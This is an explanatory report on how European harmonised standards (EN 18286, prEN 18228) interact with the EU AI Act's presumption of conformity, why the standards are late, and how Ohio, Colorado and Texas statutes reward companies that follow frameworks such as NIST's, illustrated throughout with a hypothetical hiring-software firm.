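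The ranking firm could do the same with its bias test. It would have to explain why the test is suitable, what data it used and why the result is good enough. It could also combine methods, for example by following a cited standard for event logs and using its own approach to human oversight.

In principle, the firm's own method could be better than the standard, but the firm would have to persuade an authority of that without an agreed reference. A breach of the Act's main duties on providers can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A small company will probably find it cheaper to follow the standard, even if it dislikes parts of the standard.

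### Who can object

Once the Commission has cited a standard, only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection. The objector must explain why the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

A company, trade union or campaign group has no right to object. It can comment on the draft during the public enquiry, and afterwards try to persuade a government or the Parliament to object. The Commission rules on any objection, even though it approved the standard itself.

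A problem with a single product can also lead to a review of the standard. If a national authority acts against an AI system and the Commission agrees that a flaw in the standard caused the problem, it must apply the same objection procedure. Otherwise, other companies could keep relying on the flawed standard.

### EN 18286 and its Annex ZA

CEN and CENELEC put the draft of EN 18286 to a public enquiry in late 2025, and a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. They adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it became applicable on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

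The standard covers only the provider's quality management system, which Article 17 of the Act requires, and sets no performance limits for products. CEN-CENELEC therefore overstated its effect when it announced that "this standard changes everything".

In the draft of EN 18286, "quality" means meeting regulatory requirements, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect. Under the draft, ranking software that employers like would still be of poor quality if it failed to keep the logs the Act requires.

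A harmonised standard has an annex (Annex ZA in EN 18286) that matches its clauses to the law. The annex matters because the presumption extends only to requirements that the standard covers. Article 17(1) lists 13 things a quality management system must include, and the October 2025 draft has a clause on each. The table pairs them by heading.

| What Article 17(1) requires | Clauses in the draft |
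|---|---|
| (a) A strategy for complying with the law, including how to manage changes | 4.4 and 9.3 |
| (b) to (d) Procedures for design, development, quality control and testing | 8.3 and 8.4 |
| (e) The technical specifications to apply | 4.4.3 |
| (f) Data management | 8.5 |
| (g) The risk management system that Article 9 requires | 8.1 |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| (i) Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 |
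| (j) Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 |
| (k) Record-keeping | 4.5 |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | 7.1 and 9.2 |
| (m) Responsibilities of managers and staff | 5 |

A clause may not cover everything in the corresponding point even if their headings match, so a provider should check Annex ZA in the published edition before relying on the presumption of conformity.

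Article 17 requires a provider's quality system to include a risk management system, and Article 9 sets out what that system must do. EN 18286 helps the provider fit risk management into the way it runs its business. But the provider needs another standard, prEN 18228, which is still a draft, for a presumption that the risk management itself meets Article 9.

The same applies to the other essential requirements. EN 18286 requires the ranking firm to choose a method of meeting each one and document its choice, but doesn't specify whether a shortlisting ratio of 0.70 is acceptable. The firm could follow the standard fully and still sell software that violates Article 10 because its training data leaves out older applicants.

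Some provisions of Article 17 make compliance easier for particular companies and don't depend on a standard. Providers that already have a quality system under another EU product law, such as makers of medical devices, can add the AI requirements to it instead of creating a second system. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Small and medium-sized companies can comply with parts of Article 17 in a simplified way if they have no partner or linked companies. The Act originally allowed this only for the smallest firms, but the 2026 amendment extended it. The Commission must publish guidelines on which parts they can simplify. A small provider may therefore want to wait for the guidelines before paying to implement all of EN 18286.

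The draft also goes beyond Article 17 in places. It has a clause on environmental sustainability, which Article 17 doesn't mention, and an annex of advice on consulting people about their fundamental rights. A company that wants to claim it follows the whole standard may therefore have to do more than the law requires.

### A presumption for the wrong section?

Article 40(1) of the AI Act creates a presumption of conformity that, for high-risk systems, covers "the requirements set out in Section 2 of this Chapter", which are Articles 8 to 15. But Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers and other companies. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives no presumption to a provider that follows EN 18286.

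The Commission's documents differ on whether a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Its standardisation request asked for a standard on quality management, but a recital in that request mentions a presumption only for Articles 9 to 15. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote as if a standard could also give one for Article 17. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, wrote more cautiously that the standard would "hopefully" do so once the Commission had cited it.

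The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the matter unsettled in July 2026, because it added a passage to Article 40(2) rather than adding Section 3 to Article 40(1). The new passage directs the Commission to request standards or similar documents for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as the makers of surgical robots. These documents should facilitate a "presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3.

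The amendment therefore shows that lawmakers thought a standard could create a presumption of conformity with Section 3. A recital also refers to cited standards that create a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". But the new passage only covers what the Commission is to request and does not require authorities to presume conformity.

A court would probably accept the presumption for EN 18286. Without it, the new reference to Section 3 would have little meaning, and lawmakers had no obvious reason to want standards to help with a company's risk management but not with its quality system. But an authority could argue that lawmakers amended the paragraph right after Article 40(1) and would have changed Article 40(1) too if they had wanted the presumption to apply.

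The uncertainty poses little risk to the ranking firm. If an authority refused to apply the presumption, the firm would have to prove that its quality system satisfies Article 17, mainly with the records it had already kept under EN 18286. Compliance with a standard that the Commission has examined and cited would be strong evidence even without a formal presumption. The uncertainty would matter more in a close case, where the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

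### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 was already available when JTC 21 was working on quality management, and many companies would have liked to use one certificate everywhere. But according to Smith, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

The Commission later told the Ombudsman that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17 because the two management systems had "foundational differences" in their concept of risk and their overall objective.

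Risk in ISO/IEC 42001 can include good effects and effects on the company itself, whereas risk in the AI Act covers only harm. Suppose the ranking firm is considering a feature that would win it several large customers but would wrongly reject more disabled applicants. The possible sales are part of the risk under the ISO definition but not under the Act's.

ISO/IEC 42001 serves the organisation's own objectives, whereas the system required by Article 17 must make sure that each high-risk product complies with the Act. That system therefore has to cover specific duties, such as monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents.

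The difference over risk may be smaller in practice than it sounds. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers harm to individuals and societies, so a conscientious company would find much the same dangers under either definition. The difference in objective is harder to reconcile. Article 17 applies to every provider of a high-risk system, but a company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope excludes the product an authority wants to examine.

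However, a certified company does not have to start again. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) advises companies that already use the ISO standard to map their existing system to their obligations under the Act. BSI sells both documents, but the advice is sensible because internal audits, training records and management reviews can be used for both standards.

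### Common specifications as a fallback

The New Approach depends on private organisations delivering suitable standards. If they don't, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity.

The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has first requested a standard and one of these things has happened:

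- No European standards organisation accepted the request.
- The organisations missed the deadline.
- The standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

There must also be no cited standard that covers the requirements in question, and none expected within a reasonable period. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

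Common specifications are slightly less voluntary than harmonised standards. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution meets the Act's requirements at least as well as the specifications would, whereas a provider that does not follow a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the law.

Article 41 has the same gap as Article 40(1), since for high-risk systems it refers only to Section 2. If CEN and CENELEC had failed to produce EN 18286, the Commission would have had no clear power to adopt a common specification on quality management instead.

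Despite its concern about delays, the Commission had no plans for common specifications on AI when it replied to the Ombudsman. It preferred to support JTC 21 and possibly fill gaps with guidance, but it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This reluctance makes sense, because the Commission would need its own technical experts to write the specifications, and companies might delay their preparations until they knew which text would apply.

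Common specifications also face practical objections. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's national trade board, warns that a copyright question about them is still unresolved and that the EU risks fragmentation if it extends them to more laws before reforming the wider standards system.

The Commission proposed that reform in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and clarify when it can fall back on common specifications. It would also let companies use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while a full standard is being developed. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the member states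 still have to agree, so the reform may come too late for the first AI standards.

### When ignoring a standard brings in an outside assessor

For most high-risk systems, a standard affects only what a provider has to prove, but for biometric systems it can also affect who checks compliance. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or recognise their emotions, where the law permits them.

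Suppose a company sells software that identifies banned fans in a stadium's camera footage. Under Article 43(1), if the company has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements in Section 2, it can either assess the software itself or hire an outside assessor (a "notified body"). If it has applied only part of the standards, or none of them, it must use a notified body.

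A provider of a high-risk biometric system must also use an outside assessor if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist. EN 18286 would not remove this obligation, because it covers Article 17 and not the requirements in Section 2. If the standards for Section 2 are still missing when the rules for these systems start to apply in December 2027, every provider will need an outside assessor, including those willing to follow a standard. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the outside assessment is compulsory only for the restricted part.

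An outside assessment is a considerable burden. According to SpringLex's *Annex 7*, a copy of the relevant annex to the Act, the company has to submit its technical documentation, documents covering all of its quality system, and a written declaration that it has not applied to another notified body. The notified body can ask for access to the training and test data and carry out its own tests. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model itself. If the software is for the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

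A company can avoid outside scrutiny of its face recognition system by following a voluntary standard. The reasoning is that a good standard leaves less for an assessor to judge, while a company using its own method needs someone to check whether that method is sound. This is reasonable if the standards are precise, but if they mostly tell the company to set its own criteria, self-assessment would leave the important decisions unchecked.

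A similar rule applies to some physical products. EU toy safety law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this kind of self-assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. The amendment makes clear that adding high-risk AI does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

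The ranking firm, by contrast, assesses its own software whether or not it follows a standard. It checks that its quality system satisfies Article 17 and that its technical documentation shows compliance with Section 2. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that EU law requires on many products, and registers the software in an EU database.

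If a firm that makes hiring tools ignores every harmonised standard, it loses the presumption of conformity but still approves its own product. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment of these tools. Until it does, the first outsider to check the firm's work may well be a national authority responding to a complaint from a rejected applicant.

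## What would the European AI risk management standard require, and why is it late?

prEN 18228 would require the provider of a high-risk AI system to work out how the system could harm people, decide how much of that risk is acceptable, and reduce the risk to that level. The draft does not name an acceptable level. CEN and CENELEC wanted it ready by the end of 2026, but it now looks unlikely to appear before spring 2027. The EU has meanwhile postponed the legal duties the standard is meant to support.

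### What Article 9 demands

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to run a risk management system for each high-risk product throughout its life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. The firm with the ranking software must therefore address biased scores, but not an employer's decision to hire fewer people.

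The provider's measures must eliminate or reduce each risk through design as far as is "technically feasible". The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 doesn't specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider makes it first, and an authority may disagree later.

The feasibility test may require a company to do better than its own limit. Suppose the competitor that set its limit at 0.65 gets a ratio of 0.70, and knows that retraining would raise it to 0.82 without making the software less accurate. Releasing the software unchanged would probably still breach Article 9, because a better result was feasible. Under the NIST AI RMF, the competitor could release it at 0.70 without retraining.

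Article 9 also requires the provider to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, test the system against them, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

### From hazard to remaining risk

The draft turns these duties into a 71-page procedure. The table matches its clauses to Article 9 by subject.

| What Article 9 requires | Clauses in the draft | What the ranking firm might do |
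|---|---|---|
| A continuous process | 4 and 5 | Assign responsibilities, set limits and open a risk management file |
| Identifying risks | 6.2 | List the ways applicants could suffer unfair rejection |
| Estimating and evaluating risks | 6.3 and 7 | Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and compare it with the limits |
| Testing | 8 | Run old applications through the software, then try it with a real employer |
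| Reducing risks | 9 | Retrain the model or remove a feature |
| Judging what remains | 9.3 and 10 | Check each remaining risk, then all of them together |
| Learning from use | 12 | Collect complaints and results from employers |

To identify risks, the provider traces a path from a hazard to a harm. For the ranking software, the hazard might be a model that gives low scores to people with career breaks. In one scenario, an employer sets a cut-off score and nobody reads the applications below it. A qualified applicant who took two years off to care for a parent is then in a hazardous situation, and the harm is losing a fair chance at the job. Breaking the path into steps is useful because the provider can intervene at any of them, for example by retraining the model or stopping employers from setting a cut-off.

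The separate check on overall risk catches problems that accumulate. Suppose the firm finds ten independent faults, each with a 1% chance of wrongly excluding a qualified applicant. It might accept each one alone, but together they give that applicant a 9.6% chance of wrongful exclusion, which would fail an overall limit of 5%.

This method comes from product safety, especially medical devices. CEN-CENELEC took the draft's definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices. The method suits an AI fall detector well because engineers can count missed falls and doctors can grade injuries.

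Fundamental rights are harder to handle in this way. Some, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute, while the law allows justified limits on others, such as privacy. A provider can't simply multiply the probability of an interference by its severity and treat a small result as acceptable. According to CEN-CENELEC's contents list, the draft has an annex on this problem, covering who has a legal duty to respect a right, how strongly the law protects it and how to assess the extent of an interference. But the annex is informative, so a provider could claim to follow the standard without using it.

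### Harm to people, not to the company

The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the provider. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can affect people in one of those ways. For example, the draft does not cover the risk of a warehouse robot crushing a pallet of shoes, but it does cover the risk of the robot crushing a worker or cutting the power to a hospital.

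This follows Article 9, so the ranking firm can't offset wrongful rejections against new customers, as ISO's broader definition of risk might allow.

An earlier draft had a wider scope. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21, described a draft that covered effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large" and explicitly considered the needs of vulnerable people. It also mentioned that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope in the May 2026 draft is limited to the three kinds of harm in Article 9 and doesn't mention vulnerable people. The draft's clauses may still cover vulnerable people, and will need to if the standard is to support all of Article 9.

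The narrower scope should make the standard easier to apply, but it leaves less room to address harms spread thinly across society, such as the combined effect of many employers using the same ranking software.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Under the draft, providers must set "objective criteria" for the risk they will accept, but they choose the level themselves. ISO 14971 gives medical device makers the same freedom.

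A single level for every use would make little sense, for the same reason that NIST sets no pass mark. Even for fall detectors alone, the right level might depend on whether a nurse is in the building. How much discrimination a society will tolerate is also a political question, and a technical committee has a weaker claim to answer it than lawmakers, who could have put a number in Article 9 but didn't.

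But when neither lawmakers nor the committee chooses a level, the provider decides, and the provider profits from releasing the product. "Objective" criteria don't solve this. A limit of 0.65 for the shortlisting ratio is more lenient than one of 0.80 but just as objective, since anyone can check whether the software meets it.

Several parts of the draft should limit the provider's freedom. Management must adopt a policy for setting the criteria, and a non-binding annex covers the evidence for them. The provider must also take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, meaning what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest experimental research. A firm would struggle to justify a ratio of 0.65 if most hiring tools reach 0.80, but the constraint is weak if they all score badly.

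The medical precedent is less reassuring than it looks because an outside body must assess most higher-risk medical devices before they can go on sale in the EU, and that body can question the manufacturer's view of acceptable risk. The ranking firm, by contrast, assesses its own software. If the Commission cites prEN 18228 without changes, the firm could also gain a presumption of conformity while using a limit that nobody outside the firm has examined.

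The argument against a universal level is convincing, but it doesn't rule out levels for particular uses. A standard for hiring tools could set a minimum ratio, or require any provider that goes below a common benchmark to publish its reasons. The draft allows for this, recognising that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems. JTC 21's planned standard on bias, prEN 18283, may not do much to fill the gap. It covers bias that is unintended according to the provider's or user's own specifications for the system, so it too may depend heavily on what the provider decides.

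### A timetable that allowed ten months

The Commission's original request, in 2023, set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The AI Act was not yet law at the time, so the experts had to plan for a text that could still change. CEN-CENELEC began the risk management project on 9 April 2024, and the draft was due to go to public enquiry only ten months later, on 12 February 2025.

The draft standard went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late, according to CEN-CENELEC's project record. It took 25 months to reach this stage, and ISO/IEC 42001 took about 26, so JTC 21 was not especially slow for this kind of work. The schedule was unrealistic, particularly for a document that had to fit fundamental rights into a method designed for physical injuries.

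In February 2025, just as the risk management standard missed its first target date, a Commission review found faults in the content and fit of JTC 21's drafts. Later that year, the Commission replaced its standardisation request to match the final AI Act.

By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had decided that the normal process would take too long. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an "exceptional package of measures" to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing them would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments".

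The package also changed what happens after the enquiry. If the committee skips the formal vote, it addresses the comments in the next edition, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published.

Suppose a country votes in favour but points out that the draft has no method for estimating harm to children. Under the ordinary rules, the committee could fix this and put the new text to a vote. Companies might instead have to use the flawed edition under the package when the law starts to apply. That may be worth accepting to have a standard at all, but it makes a yes vote riskier for a country with serious reservations.

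A similar objection applies to the small drafting group, because the working groups lost their main chance to shape those six texts. CEN-CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary and that every draft would still go to a public enquiry. That answer is fair on transparency but less satisfying for an expert who had spent years on a draft, because an enquiry comment usually has less effect than helping to write the text.

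The Commission supported the package. At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). About 200 people had registered for the meeting, so what was lacking was presumably people with both the right skills and enough time to draft.

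Disagreement also slowed the work, with the risk management experts reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider how the committee had handled earlier comments. To save time, they had already set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks, which they planned to return to in 2026. A small firm might have found such a catalogue more useful than another description of the process, though the draft does include an annex of example hazards.

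The drafters finished their draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, which had decided to check each text before its enquiry rather than only afterwards. The enquiry opened nearly five months later. The early check adds to the delay, but it should reduce the risk that countries approve a standard the Commission then refuses to cite.

### The 2026 enquiry and the other drafts

The result of the enquiry on prEN 18228 does not seem to be public. The Finnish standards body, SFS, took comments until 9 July 2026 (*Ehdotuksen tiedot*, 2026), and the usual 12-week enquiry would have ended on 30 July. The German standards body ran a second consultation, on a German and English version, until 11 November.

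The standard could recover from a negative result. EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed its enquiry in January 2026. ETUC reported that too few countries voted in favour, that they represented too small a share of the population, and that the draft attracted 1,288 comments. The editor proposed a response to each comment, the experts set aside five days in London to go through the disputed ones, and the revised text then passed a formal vote. It became applicable on 14 October, less than nine months after the enquiry closed.

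If prEN 18228 moved at the same pace from 30 July, it would reach that point in late April 2027, or in early August 2027 if the committee had to wait for the German comments in November. In June 2026, CEN-CENELEC still expected to publish it on 30 March 2027.

Most of the other standards are no further along. The table gives the latest known stage of each, based on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*, and Portail Qualité's July 2026 list.

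| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Event logs | Went to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Unfinished in July 2026 |
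| prEN 18283 | Bias | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Unfinished in July 2026 |

One late standard can also delay another. The risk management draft incorporates requirements from prEN 18229-1, which it describes as covering logs, transparency and human oversight. JTC 21 has since split that document into three and will have to correct the reference. A provider can't fully apply the risk standard until the documents it depends on exist.

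The standards on bias and datasets may matter most to the ranking firm, because prEN 18228 would require it to set a limit for unfair results, but these two should help it measure them. In February, the experts hoped to send the bias and dataset standards to the Commission by 15 June, before any enquiry.

### How the law came to wait

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025, during the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would link those dates to the availability of standards and other support.

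Under the proposal, the rules for the listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support was available, and the rules for products 12 months after. Even without that confirmation, the rules would have applied by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for products.

Parliament and the member states kept the proposal's two final dates but removed the link to the standards, so the rules in Regulation 2026/1744 now start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. Compared with the proposal, the EU gave up only the chance of an earlier start. Under the proposal, if the Commission had confirmed on 30 April 2027 that support was ready, the duties on hiring tools would have begun on 30 October, about a month sooner.

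In return, companies know when to be ready. Fixed dates also avoid rewarding delay. Companies help write the standards, and some would benefit if the law applied later, so a law that waited for the standards could have given them a reason to work slowly. There is no sign that anyone stalled on purpose.

The European Union justified the postponement mainly by arguing that companies would have to spend much more on compliance without standards or guidance. It also blamed member states that had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act, so faster work by JTC 21 would not have solved the whole problem.

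Banks, whose credit scoring systems are often high-risk under the Act, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Some governments had gone further and called for a freeze on parts of the Act, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Civil society groups, by contrast, were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

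The companies have a reasonable point about cost, especially for small firms that can't afford to guess what "acceptable" means and then rebuild their product if they guess wrong. But the postponement leaves the people the Act is meant to protect without some of its safeguards for longer. An applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 can still use discrimination law, but Article 9 won't yet require the provider to have checked for bias.

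The effect can last well beyond 2027 because of a grace period. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules start, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The ranking firm could release its software to private employers in November 2027 and sell it for years before Article 9 applied to it. Many AI companies will lose this exemption fairly soon because they update their products often. But the exemption still gives them a reason to launch early and avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the product safer.

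The standards could still miss the new dates. CADE reports that several are not expected until April 2027 and that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case the standards are late. The guidelines could explain Article 9, but they would not give the ranking firm a presumption of conformity.

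## Can a statute reward companies for following a voluntary standard?

A statute can reward companies for following a voluntary standard, usually by giving them a defence or by making it harder to prove that they were careless. Ohio did this for data security in 2018, and Colorado and Texas later tried it for AI. Colorado has since voted to repeal its version, which probably never protected anyone. The Texas defence is narrower than some lawyers have described it. Newer state laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly require developers to explain how they use standards.

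### Four legal designs

The ways of writing a standard into a law differ mainly in who has to prove what:

- **Incorporation by reference** makes the standard part of the law. Companies must follow it, and an authority only has to prove that a company didn't. China's mandatory standard for labelling AI content has this effect.
- **A rebuttable presumption** applies once a company proves that it did certain things. The court then assumes that the company met a broader duty, such as reasonable care, unless the authority proves otherwise. The EU's presumption of conformity belongs here.
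- **An affirmative defence** comes into play after someone shows that the company broke the law or caused harm. The company escapes liability if it proves that it followed the standard and met any other conditions.
- **A duty to explain** requires a company to describe how it uses standards, but not to use any particular one. The authority has to prove that the description is missing or misleading.

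The choice between a presumption and an affirmative defence matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the evidence doesn't show whether an employer chose its hiring software carefully. The employer wins if it has earned a presumption of reasonable care, but loses if it is relying on an affirmative defence and can't show that it followed the standard.

### The model: Ohio's defence for data breaches

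The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* entitles a business sued over stolen personal data to "an affirmative defense" if it had a written cybersecurity programme, complied with it, and can show that the programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The law took effect on 2 November 2018. LexisNexis called Ohio the first state to encourage strong security in this way instead of punishing businesses that fall short of a specific framework.

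Ohio's statute lists six options for businesses in general, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the Center for Internet Security's controls and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. Businesses already subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health data, can rely on those. The programme also has to suit the business, so a corner shop doesn't need the same safeguards as a bank.

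Suppose thieves steal 50,000 customer records from an online shoe shop, and the customers sue for negligence. The shop must prove that it had a suitable programme and that its staff followed it. If the programme required staff to install security updates within 30 days and they took five months, the defence would probably fail. If the shop proves both points, the customers lose, however much the theft cost them.

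The defence covers only tort claims, meaning civil claims for wrongs such as negligence. It would not help the shop if a customer sued it for breach of contract.

Proving conformity may be the hardest part. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warned businesses that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A business that chooses ISO/IEC 27001 can show a certificate, but it would still have to prove that it followed its own programme.

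### What Colorado enacted and then removed

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used both a presumption and a defence. It required companies that use high-risk AI, such as an employer using the ranking software, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

If the employer met its detailed duties under the Act, the court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. One duty was to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. Following the NIST framework was not enough for the presumption, because the employer also had to carry out an impact assessment every year, notify applicants and give rejected ones a chance to appeal. Even if the employer did all this, the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, could still try to prove that it had not taken reasonable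 care.

To use the affirmative defence, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, internal review or adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail). It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance" with a recognised framework.

The Act's rule on risk programmes joined the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with "or", but its defence joined them with "and". On a literal reading, a company that followed only ISO/IEC 42001 could use the defence only if that standard also counted as "another" recognised framework. That would be odd, because the Act had just named the standard.

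Unlike Ohio's defence, Colorado's protections applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. A company would not have been able to use either protection against a rejected applicant who sued under ordinary discrimination law.

The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, after an earlier delay. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged it in federal court. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Colorado's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the Act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

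The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, names neither NIST nor ISO. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old presumption and defence remain on the statute book in December 2026, but companies have no use for them because nobody is enforcing the Act. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

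Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor correctly describes the change as the removal of a safe harbour, but Colorado also removed the duty of reasonable care against discrimination, which had made the safe harbour useful. The new law mainly requires notices, records and, where commercially reasonable, human review of decisions that go against someone. It usually gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, and complying with it is not a defence under any other law.

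The Electronic Privacy Information Center criticised the repeal because it removed many safety and testing requirements (EPIC (2026)). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, told CBS News (2026) that the 2024 Act was "pretty aggressive". With the repeal, employers in Colorado have lost one legal reason to adopt a risk management framework.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, most of which depend on intent. For example, nobody may develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results are not enough to prove that intent. The ranking software's ratio of 0.70 would therefore not break this law by itself.

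Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to cure the violation. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one, which could reach $1.2 million after 30 days.

Texas presumes that every company used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a standard. This presumption may have little effect, because the state's bans concern what a company intended, not how careful it was.

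The defence that involves NIST is more useful but hard to read. A company is not liable if it "discovers a violation" in one of these ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing
- following guidelines from a state agency
- an internal review process, if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework

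Lawyers have interpreted the last item differently. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats substantial compliance with NIST as a defence in its own right. Another law firm's summary, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, lists compliance as a way of discovering a violation. The statute is narrower than either reading, because compliance with NIST only allows a company to rely on its internal review, and that review must have found the violation.

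The NIST clause therefore adds less than it seems to. A company that finds a violation through testing or a complaint has a defence even if it doesn't follow NIST. Unlike Colorado, Texas doesn't require the company to cure the violation to use the defence. A court might hesitate to protect a company that discovered a violation and let it continue, but the text doesn't clearly deny that company the defence.

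### A company that claims to follow NIST

Suppose a manager at the ranking firm secretly sets the software to give lower scores to applicants over 50 because a large customer asked for younger staff. A rejected applicant complains to the attorney general, who investigates and notifies the firm. The firm changes the setting but can't undo the rejections, so the attorney general decides that it has not cured the violation and sues. The firm responds that it follows NIST's guidance on AI risk.

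The firm first has to identify a framework that counts. NIST's Generative AI Profile is a poor match for software that only predicts who will do well in a job. The Texas Act still covers such software because, as Norton Rose Fulbright points out, its definition of AI includes predictive systems. The firm should probably rely on the NIST AI RMF itself or on ISO/IEC 42001, either of which could qualify as another recognised framework.

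The firm then has to show substantial compliance, which the Act doesn't define. A court could sensibly ask whether the firm applied the NIST subcategories that bear on the alleged violation. Counting how many it applied would be a worse test, because some matter far more than others in a given case. In a discrimination case, a firm that skipped the subcategory on fairness testing would have trouble claiming substantial compliance, even though NIST allowed it to do so.

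Since NIST sets no pass mark, the court would have to look at the one the firm set for itself. The firm should produce dated records of that pass mark, its reasons for choosing it, the test results and what it did about them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the firm's work on the ranking software would also help.

Judging each company against the minimum score it set for itself can produce unfair results. A firm that scored 0.78 against a minimum of 0.80 would look worse than a competitor that scored 0.70 against a minimum of 0.65. A court could correct for this by asking whether each minimum was reasonable, but then the judge, rather than NIST, would be deciding how much risk is acceptable.

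Finally, the firm has to show that its internal review discovered the violation. It would have a good defence if its quarterly check found that the ratio for applicants over 50 had fallen from 0.90 to 0.55, and staff traced the fall to the manager's setting before the attorney general wrote to them. If the firm first learned of the setting from the attorney general's notice, excellent NIST records would not satisfy the internal review clause, although the firm might argue that the notice was "feedback". On Jackson Walker's broader reading, the records could be enough.

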